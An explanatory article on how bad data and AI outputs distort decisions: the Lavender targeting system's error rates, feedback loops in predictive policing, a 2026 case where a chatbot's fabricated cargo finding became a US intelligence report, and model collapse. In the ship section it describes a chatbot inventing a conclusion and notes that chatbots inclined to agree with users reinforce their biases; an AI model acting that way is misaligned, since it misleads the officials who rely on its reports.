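Loose labels were one reported cause of Lavender's errors, but may not have been the main one. According to B., most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Others happened because a resident had the same name and nickname as an operative. These are faults in operating data, since the model may have classified the phone's former owner correctly. But B. could count only the mistakes that officers recognised. If the army's definition of an operative included a rescue worker, officers would not have seen flagging him as a mistake.

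### What an error rate of 10 percent means

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender had correctly identified 90% of them, and the army then approved the system for sweeping use. The 10% error rate is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, not the share of innocent people whom the system flags.

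The following figures are illustrative and do not describe Lavender. In a population of 1,000,000, 3% belong to an armed group. A system correctly flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 960,300 | 963,300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 36,700 people flagged, 9,700 are not members, so about 26% of the flags are wrong. The system makes a mistake about only one non-member in a hundred, but there are 32 times as many non-members as members. In general, if *b* is the share of members in the population (the base rate), *d* the share of members that the system detects and *f* the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, then:

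share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *b*) × *f* ÷ [*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

When members are rare, *b* is small and non-members dominate the result. The same arithmetic applies to police risk scores and any other search for a small group in a large population.

Lavender's reported 10% is the share of flags that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 26% in this example, not the 1%. If the invented system had wrongly flagged 10% of all non-members, it would have produced 97,000 false positives, and 78% of its flags would have been wrong. If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people in a territory of 2.3 million, or roughly one non-member in 600. Leaving out women and children makes such a low rate somewhat easier to achieve. But it is still remarkably low for a model working from phone records and social contacts, which is reason enough to ask how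 the army measured it.

The sample of 300 people was probably large enough, since chance would typically shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points. The standard the checkers used matters much more. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the 10% as people who did not belong to its military wing. A rescue worker on the payroll of a Hamas ministry could count as affiliated with Hamas but would not belong to its military wing.

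Suppose the checkers look at 1,000 flagged people and use the same loose definition as the training labels. They judge 900 flags correct and 100 wrong, and report an error rate of 10%. If 200 of the 900 are in fact rescue workers and police officers with no military role, the real number of wrong flags is 300, or 30%. As a formula, with *e* for the measured error rate and *c* for the share of "correct" flags that a stricter definition would reject:

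real error rate = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *c*

Checking a larger sample in the same way would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Finding the missing 200 requires a check that uses a separate definition and, preferably, separate evidence. The definition the army's checkers used is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 10% understates the real rate, or by how much.

The figure also holds only for the threshold at which the army measured it. B. said that on days when there were too few targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and that the total changed constantly because it "depends on where you set the bar". When the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to flag civil defence staff and police officers. In the invented population, a lower threshold might find 95% of members and wrongly flag 3% of others. The list would then grow by 20,900 people, of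 whom 1,500 would be members, so about 93% of the additional flags would be wrong. An error rate measured on the earlier list would not reflect this.

### Checking each result

Such a tool can still be useful. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining many sources into a rigorous picture of a potential target. A list on which 26% of the names are wrong is a poor basis for choosing targets, but it is quite useful for deciding whom to investigate, since 74% of the people on it are members, compared with 3% of the population.

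If analysts in the illustrative example investigated all 36,700 people and cleared nine out of ten non-members without wrongly clearing any members, 970 non-members would remain on a list of 27,970, or about 3.5%. At one hour per person, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. They would also need evidence that did not come from the model or its training labels.

The officers Abraham interviewed described a much quicker check. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to confirm that the voice was a man's, since the armed wings were assumed to have no women. This would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen somebody. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

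Some of the officers defended this. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in wartime, so the army had to accept the margin of error. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort a person's judgement, but it assumes that the statistics came from sound labels. A system without emotions would still apply a bad definition if its labels were based on one.

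RUSI also found no sign of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without one, an officer who recognised a rescue worker would have prevented only that one error, and the model would have kept flagging similar people.

### Finding the person and counting the neighbours

Even a correct score does not show where a person is or who else is there. Abraham reported that a separate tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and alerted officers when they came home. Human Rights Watch later confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but not how it works. The organization considers phone data alone too inaccurate for this purpose. Cell tower data gives only a phone's approximate position, and people in a war often change phones or numbers.

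Another tool tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each part of northern Gaza. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from this tool in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with details such as troop presence, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the army used it, but the data resembled press descriptions of the monitoring system and also seemed to be used to predict civilian harm.

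Two such errors can multiply. For example, an old census might list 1,000 residents on a block where 1,300 lived before the war, and half of those 1,300 have since left. Of every 100 phones normally active there, 50 have gone with their owners and another 30 are dead because Israel has cut the electricity. The system detects the remaining 20, calculates that 80% of the residents have left, and estimates that 200 people remain, when the true number is 650.

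Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. The army denies this. If it did happen, wrongly marking one person as an operative could have led to the deaths of a whole family, and the army might also have underestimated how many people were in that family.

### The army's account and the evidence since 2024

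When the investigation appeared in April 2024, the army denied that it used AI to identify operatives or that it had a "kill list". Tweakers' *'Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren'* reports that the army told CNN that the tool was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that an analyst had to verify independently that each target was legitimate.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its directors write in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the intended target was not in the house the army bombed. The Israeli army (IDF) replied that it could not verify the witnesses' identities and that only people select and approve strikes.

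An unnamed military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* said that the Lavender database produces "up-to-date layers of information on the operatives of an organized armed group". The source said that intelligence work is followed by planning, legal review and a commander's decision, with a possible reassessment just before the strike. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the Israeli army's 1 October statement that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike".

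Much of the army's account is compatible with what the officers described. A database can contain scores from a machine-learning model, and a person who spends 20 seconds on a name has still made the decision. The accounts conflict mainly over whether analysts independently examined each person. The army mostly cites its binding directives on this point, while the officers describe what they did in a few chaotic weeks. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so the army's description may be accurate for most of the war but wrong about its beginning.

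The army also objects that the film's witnesses generally knew only the early stages of targeting. According to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had taken part in final authorisation and that its reporting also drew on leaked classified documents and more than 100 sources familiar with the systems. This makes it much harder to dismiss the 2024 account as the story of six disgruntled officers. Later stages of approval can correct a mistaken identity only if someone there has new evidence about who the person is. Without it, a lawyer who receives a file describing a rescue worker as an operative may approve the strike in good faith.

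In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their June 2026 paper, which argues that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. That law presumes that a person is a civilian, and a score based on resemblance tends to reverse the presumption. Also in June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned governments not to accept probabilistic outputs in place of legal assessment.

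Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, doubts that better accuracy would have helped much, because a faster supply of targets leads to more strikes. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than 400 a day, although these included buildings as well as people. Ben Daniel argues that at that pace, a human signature on each strike shows very little about who is being killed. The list of people the army labelled as operatives for training and the results of its sample check would show much more, but neither is public.

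## Predictive policing and biased crime records

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Person-based systems score individuals, much as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. Place-based systems rank small areas of a city so that officers can patrol the ones with the most forecast crime. They learn from crime records, which depend partly on where officers have already been, so a bad forecast can lead to new records that seem to confirm it.

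Most of the well-known studies date from 2016 to 2019 and concern PredPol, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that PredPol later became Geolitica and that SoundThinking has since absorbed its clients. The studies therefore concern a past product, but police still forecast crime from the same kinds of records.

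### From old crimes to patrol maps

PredPol divided a city into boxes measuring 500 by 500 feet. It used only the type, place and time of each recorded crime, and borrowed its method from research on earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the formula for the expected crime rate λ in a box at time *t*:

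λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

The background rate μ is the box's usual level of crime. The sum runs over past crimes in the box, each at a time *tᵢ*. θ is the average number of further crimes each one sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary at first adds 0.02 expected crimes per day, falling to 0.01 after a week and 0.001 after a month.

Officers then received a map of the highest-scoring boxes for their shift. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that PredPol told them to spend about six minutes per hour there. The formula treats a box with no crime the same as a box where crime occurred but nobody recorded it.

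### What a crime record measures

A crime enters a police database only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and an officer then records it. Each of these steps fails more often in some neighbourhoods than in others.

Victims or witnesses report about 80% of recorded crimes, and police report about 6% on the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, a 2024 paper on crime forecasts. But many crimes are missing from these records. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites an analysis of three decades of American victim surveys in which only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes were reported to the police. Reporting also depends on trust in the police. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer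 emergency calls.

The crime that police discover depends on where officers go and what they look for. Isaac gives the example of New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. Without the change in policing, marijuana use would have had to rise about 21-fold to explain the increase in arrests.

These errors are systematic but can run in opposite directions. Heavy patrolling makes a neighbourhood look more criminal than it is, while distrust of the police can make one look safer than it is.

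### Oakland's drug records

To measure the bias in police records, researchers need an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) built one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population (simulated residents who match the city's demographics) to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

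Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, apart from differences in population density, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

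In a second simulation, they assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those additional crimes to its data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the places it had already targeted.

The Outline's *Predictive policing* reported that Oakland's police decided not to use PredPol, so none of this happened on the city's streets. PredPol also said that it left drug offences out of its forecasts. A weakness in the estimate of true drug crime is that it assumes people commit drug crimes where they live, according to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the human rights research group HRDAG. Street dealing may well be more concentrated than drug use, which could explain part of the 200-fold gap, though hardly all of it. The study makes a strong case that the algorithm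 reproduces any skew in its records, but it does not measure what PredPol did in any real city.

### Two districts with equal crime

A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions affect the data it later receives. A lender, for instance, can only find out whether people repay by lending to them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this mathematically for police patrols, representing crime records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, an officer goes to the district of that colour, and any crime the officer discovers adds another ball of the same colour.

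Suppose two districts, Dockside and Hillside, have the same amount of crime. The police have patrolled Dockside more in the past, so they start with 60 crime records from there and 40 from Hillside. Every month they send out 100 patrols, and each patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. The table gives Dockside's records first.

| Month | Patrols in proportion to records | Dockside's share | All patrols to the higher district | Dockside's share |
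|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 180 and 120 | 60% | 260 and 40 | 87% |
| 3 | 240 and 160 | 60% | 360 and 40 | 90% |

With proportional patrols, Dockside's share stays at 60% indefinitely. The gap in recorded crimes still grows from 20 to 80, which could look like a worsening crime problem in Dockside. If every patrol instead goes to the district with more records, Dockside's share rises towards 100%, and nobody finds out that Hillside has just as much crime. PredPol's rule was closer to this second one, since it sent officers to the top-ranked boxes, although the boxes changed from day to day and officers also recorded crimes elsewhere.

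The number of crimes found varies from one real patrol to another. Ensign and colleagues showed that when crime rates are equal, the proportional rule settles on a random share centred on the starting share. Dockside would usually end up with between 50% and 69% of the patrols if the records started at 60 and 40, but between about 30% and 86% if they started at six and four.

If the true crime rates differ even slightly, the proportional rule eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. In the paper's example, this happens when officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, but it can take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 records and the police never delete any, the first district's records would have to grow about 58-fold before the second district's share of all records reached even 60%. Software that discards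 old records, as PredPol did, shifts patrols faster because the early, balanced records disappear.

The researchers also ran the model with Oakland's figures, comparing the district with the most drug records (609) with a randomly chosen district (7). Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 61% of the patrols, but in simulations lasting 1,000 days, it ended up with all of them.

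Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents of Dockside and Hillside each report 50 crimes a month, Dockside's share of patrols under the proportional rule falls from 60% to about 55% in three months and continues towards 50%. Under the other rule, it would still settle at 75%. With Oakland's crime rates, and with reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 66% of the patrols instead of 61%, a much smaller error than before.

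That result depends on residents of both districts reporting crime equally often. If Dockside's residents trust the police less and report only 30 crimes a month while Hillside's report 50, the proportional rule eventually gives Dockside 37.5% of the patrols, which is too few, even though it began with too many.

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. The police leave out a larger share of the crimes they discover in districts they were more likely to visit. In the first month, Dockside gets 60% of the patrols, so the police keep each of its 60 new records with a probability of 40%. They keep each of Hillside's 40 with a probability of 60%. On average, this adds 24 records for each district, which matches their equal crime rates, and Dockside's share gradually falls towards half. Reports from residents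 do not need this filter. In simulations, the corrected forecasts moved towards the true crime rates in both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

The correction discards more than half of the discovered crimes in this example. It also needs some patrols in both districts, so it cannot work if police never visit Hillside. Its main limit is that it assumes discovered and reported crimes track true crime, an assumption the researchers call crucial. If officers search people more aggressively in Dockside, each visit there produces more records, and the correction does not remove that bias.

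### Records from unlawful policing

Some police records are false, and changing the weight the software gives each district does not correct them. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for forecasting systems that might have learned from such records. They picked 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while government investigations or court-supervised settlements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. They then compared the dates of the misconduct with those of the data.

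In nine of the 13 jurisdictions, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the forecasting system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive. The strongest case was Chicago, where the researchers found evidence that such data went directly into the city's system. A 2015 report by a civil liberties group had found that a significant number of Chicago's street stops were unlawful, and that they fell disproportionately on Black residents. In New Orleans, the system very likely used tainted data, but there was too little public information to establish how much.

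Overlapping dates show only that a system could have used bad data, and the study did not measure how wrong any forecast was. But its evidence of misconduct is strong because it comes from official investigations and court proceedings. The researchers also found no evidence that any vendor independently checked the police records it used.

The study also casts doubt on police records of crimes reported by victims. Retired New York commanders described pressure to show falling crime, and precinct commanders reportedly went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nobody discovered this until 2015, when the force was already working with PredPol, though there is no evidence that the software used those records. Such errors would make forecasts of violence too low.

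### The Los Angeles field trial

Defenders of place-based forecasting reply that critics tested the wrong data. Most such systems use records of crimes like burglary, robbery and assault, which police usually learn about from victims. Any feedback would then lead police towards places where people are asking for help.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested this with data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol in any spare time on shift. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a crime analyst picked them on the others, and the officers did not know who had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

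The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and neither did total arrests in each division. When the algorithm chose the boxes, arrests inside them rose by between two-thirds and slightly more than double, but reported crimes there also rose.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
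|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This evidence comes from actual patrols, unlike the results of the Oakland study and the urn model. It suggests that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed. But the analysts worked for the same police force and probably relied on many of the same records, so both maps could have shared a bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that arrests are an imperfect measure of stops and searches.

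The trial also had limited power to detect a difference. Only about 6% of arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside its boxes, so even a strong bias there would barely have changed a division's total. The comparison inside the boxes is more relevant. In Southwest, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at six. The overall pattern across the three divisions was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

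Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the 2015 study of the software's effect on crime, and several of that study's authors held a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute, so an independent test is especially useful. Jabri studied a large US jurisdiction where the police added two kinds of burglary to the forecasts on 20 November 2019. PredPol kept calculating the old maps in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that no longer appeared on their maps.

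Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes when officers received the map, but racial gaps in arrests widened for serious violent crime and traffic incidents. The gap for violent crime widened because arrests of white people fell, and there is weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. Even forecasts based mainly on reported crime can lead to unequal enforcement once officers arrive.

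Jabri's results also suggest that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. When a patrol deters burglars, police record fewer burglaries, which lowers the next forecast for that box. A patrol that stops more drivers produces more traffic records, which would raise the next forecast if the software used them, but the software in this case did not.

So the defence answers much of the criticism. Forecasts of burglary and car theft probably never developed the runaway feedback seen in the simulated drug forecasts. But reported crime still depends partly on policing. Isaac cites research in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. This effect is small, and unequal trust in the police probably distorts the records more.

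The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent racial and income disparities between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. Real differences in burglary could produce some of that pattern, but nobody can say how much without a measure of crime that does not come from the police.

### What police forces use now

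Chicago ended its person-based "heat list" in 2019, partly because its scores were unreliable. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* records restrictions in New Orleans in December 2020 and a ban in Oakland the next month. The EU has banned some forecasts about individuals that are based on profiling.

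These withdrawals were due partly to biased data and partly to doubts about whether the software worked. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, reports that patrols using the algorithm in the Los Angeles trial cut crime by 7.4% compared with patrols using analysts' forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues instead give a fall of 7.4% for the algorithm and 3.5% for the analysts, and write that the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. A randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey, were right less than 1% of the time. Even a decent forecast is likely to score low when it covers small areas and short shifts, but predictions this inaccurate would have been of little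 use to a patrol officer.

Participants at a 2025 US National Academies workshop still saw a need for rigorous research on predictive policing, particularly randomised trials. In its July 2026 assessment, R Street Institute advises police to adopt such tools with caution. It reports that only six of the 161 studies in a 2024 review met the review's strongest standard of evidence. The institute prefers risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. This method reduced crime in evaluations across several cities. Its forecasts depend less on past patrols, but developers still need crime records to work out which features matter.

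Forecasting has meanwhile moved into larger products, such as SoundThinking's set of police tools. Spitler (2026) writes in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has sold police the latest version of its Gotham platform, assuring them that it can pinpoint potential crime locations. British police have run pilots that include predicting crime hotspots, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*. According to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*, a London Assembly member reported in November 2026 that the Metropolitan Police largely set its own rules for AI and that no law specifically governed police use of AI.

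Person-based forecasting also continues. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* quoted a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

Researchers still have no complete record of actual crime to test these systems against. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore. It had to treat the crimes in the city's database as all the crimes that had happened, and it applied the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood. The researchers expect that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer periods. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to audit the records by comparing areas with similar patterns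 of crime. An area whose records differ sharply from those of its peers may deserve a closer look, but the comparison cannot show how many crimes went unrecorded.

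## The false intelligence report on a Chinese cargo ship

A chatbot's answer can go directly into an official record because it is already text, whereas a police forecast affects crime records only through the officers sent out in response to it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst used a chatbot to produce a US intelligence report that described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

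The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had intelligence about the ship's cargo list from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, then circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, when they discovered how the analyst had made it and called off the boarding.

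### Four sources and many gaps

CNN relied on four unnamed sources, who did not all describe the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a long passage from CNN that shows how many of them supported each claim.

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
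| Military aircraft were in the air | 2, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |

Some retellings lost these distinctions. Ynetnews attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* attributes the two quotations in the last row to two different people.

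CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the ship's destination is also unknown. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage, a detail missing from the other accounts. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions.

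It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. Hindustan Times quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". One possibility is the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon advertised it for deep research and for formatting documents, which is roughly what the analyst did, but nobody has confirmed that the analyst used it.

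The claim that this nearly led to war is one person's judgement. In the closest precedent, in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals. The mistake caused a bitter diplomatic dispute but no fighting. An armed boarding during a war, without China's consent, would have been considerably more dangerous.

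### An error that better data might not have prevented

The records may have been accurate in this case, unlike in the Minab strike, which began with a false record. The Maritime Executive says the chatbot made up its conclusion. CNN's account supports this reading, because officials who examined the report could tell that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, which suggests that the underlying intelligence was good enough to expose the mistake.

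But they may have had other information by then, and a chatbot that accurately repeated a false web page would also have misidentified the cargo. The public material could have been wrong, or someone could have planted it for chatbots to find. The signals intelligence could have been about a different ship. Investigators would need the chat log and everything the chatbot retrieved to settle the question, and neither is public.

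Accurate data can still lead a chatbot to a false finding. In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists 40 crates of vacuum pumps, and a trade document correctly states that uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps. In a genuine intercepted message, the shipping agent asks a colleague to be discreet about a delivery. A chatbot could combine these and answer that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment. The evidence isn't enough to support that conclusion, because food packers and chip factories also use vacuum pumps, and shipping agents are often discreet for ordinary commercial reasons.

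The analyst's question can make this worse. If it already mentions nuclear weapons, a chatbot inclined to agree with its user may confirm that suspicion. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper that found such chatbots give people false confidence and leave their existing biases in place.

Suppose analysts request 10,000 assessments. Faulty data causes errors in 2% of them, and the model gets 1% of the rest wrong even though the data is sound. That makes 200 errors from the data and 98 from the model. With perfect data, about 100 errors would remain, a reduction of about two-thirds. An audit of the sources would not find those errors, because the sources would be correct. Someone would have to check whether each assessment follows from its sources.

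Giving a model the right documents usually helps, but it does not guarantee that the model will read them correctly. Kalai and colleagues' proof that models make errors even after training on true statements lends some support to this, although it concerns facts a model has to recall rather than documents it has been given.

### How a guess becomes a record

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a machine wrote it. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Ynetnews adds that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

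In the vacuum pump example, the chatbot might first answer that the cargo "could be consistent with" an enrichment programme. Told to rewrite this in the clipped style of an intelligence report, it might produce "vessel is carrying enrichment components". The "could" has gone. So have the analyst's question and any sign of which words came from the manifest and which the model added. An officer who receives the report cannot see that anything is missing. (Whether the real chatbot hedged its first answer is unknown.)

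Once the report is filed, other people and systems use it as operating data. If a second analyst asks a different chatbot about the same ship, the answer may draw on the first report, producing a second document that agrees with it. Intelligence services call this circular reporting, a problem much older than AI. If two independent reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the second only repeats the first, the chance is still 10%, but a reader who doesn't know about the repetition will think it is 1%. The repeated reviews of the Minab school's entry may have had the same effect.

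A provenance record that stayed attached to the text would let a reader trace the claim back to the chatbot. Without one, officials have to reopen the report and reconstruct how the analyst wrote it, as they did in this case. It is not publicly known whether anyone then recalled the copies already circulating.

AI-written text is also entering less secret records. The Pentagon has promoted its use of AI to write reports that Congress requires, and it is unclear how staff check their accuracy, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Congress uses these reports to oversee military spending, so an invented figure could reappear in a hearing and then in documents that cite the hearing. The article also mentions that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI in business after the research group GPTZero found numerous AI-generated errors and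 false claims in its case studies. Outsiders could check KPMG's report because it was public, but very few people could have checked the report on the ship.

### Training on AI-written text

Official reports often end up online, where developers collect training data. If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors could in principle build up from one generation to the next.

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on a dataset the first had written, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

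When models are trained on the output of other models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one manifest in 1,000 mentions a certain unusual cargo, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new manifests, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the cargo. A model trained only on those manifests could not learn that such a cargo exists, and neither could later models trained on its output. Losing rare cargoes first is a problem for an intelligence service, because those are the ones it most wants to recognise.

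The 2024 experiment was a harsh test, because in its main version each generation's text replaced the previous data completely. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, quality fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that AI-written text accumulates alongside human text and does not replace it. For a simple statistical model whose first generation has error *E*, they compared the error after *n* generations:

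new data replaces old: *n* × *E*

new data joins old: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

After ten generations, the error is 10 times *E* in the first case and about 1.55 times *E* in the second, where it cannot exceed about 1.64 times *E*. Experiments showed the same contrast in language models trained on children's stories and in models that generate images and molecules.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring, because in its mathematical setting even a 1% share of AI-generated data could stop ever larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would be with real data alone. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), several of the same researchers found that filtering the generated data could prevent the damage, even when the filter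 made mistakes.

Developers now deliberately train on large amounts of AI-written text, usually after filtering it, and their models have kept improving. Runaway collapse therefore looks like a fairly minor danger for anyone who keeps the original data and checks what they add. Mixing in human text preserves rare words and patterns, but it does not remove a false claim, such as one about nuclear components on a particular ship. One such sentence among millions of documents would not noticeably degrade a model's writing, but if enough later documents repeated it, the model could learn it as fact. A filter would catch the claim only by checking it against evidence, and in the real case that check came late.

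### The case for speed

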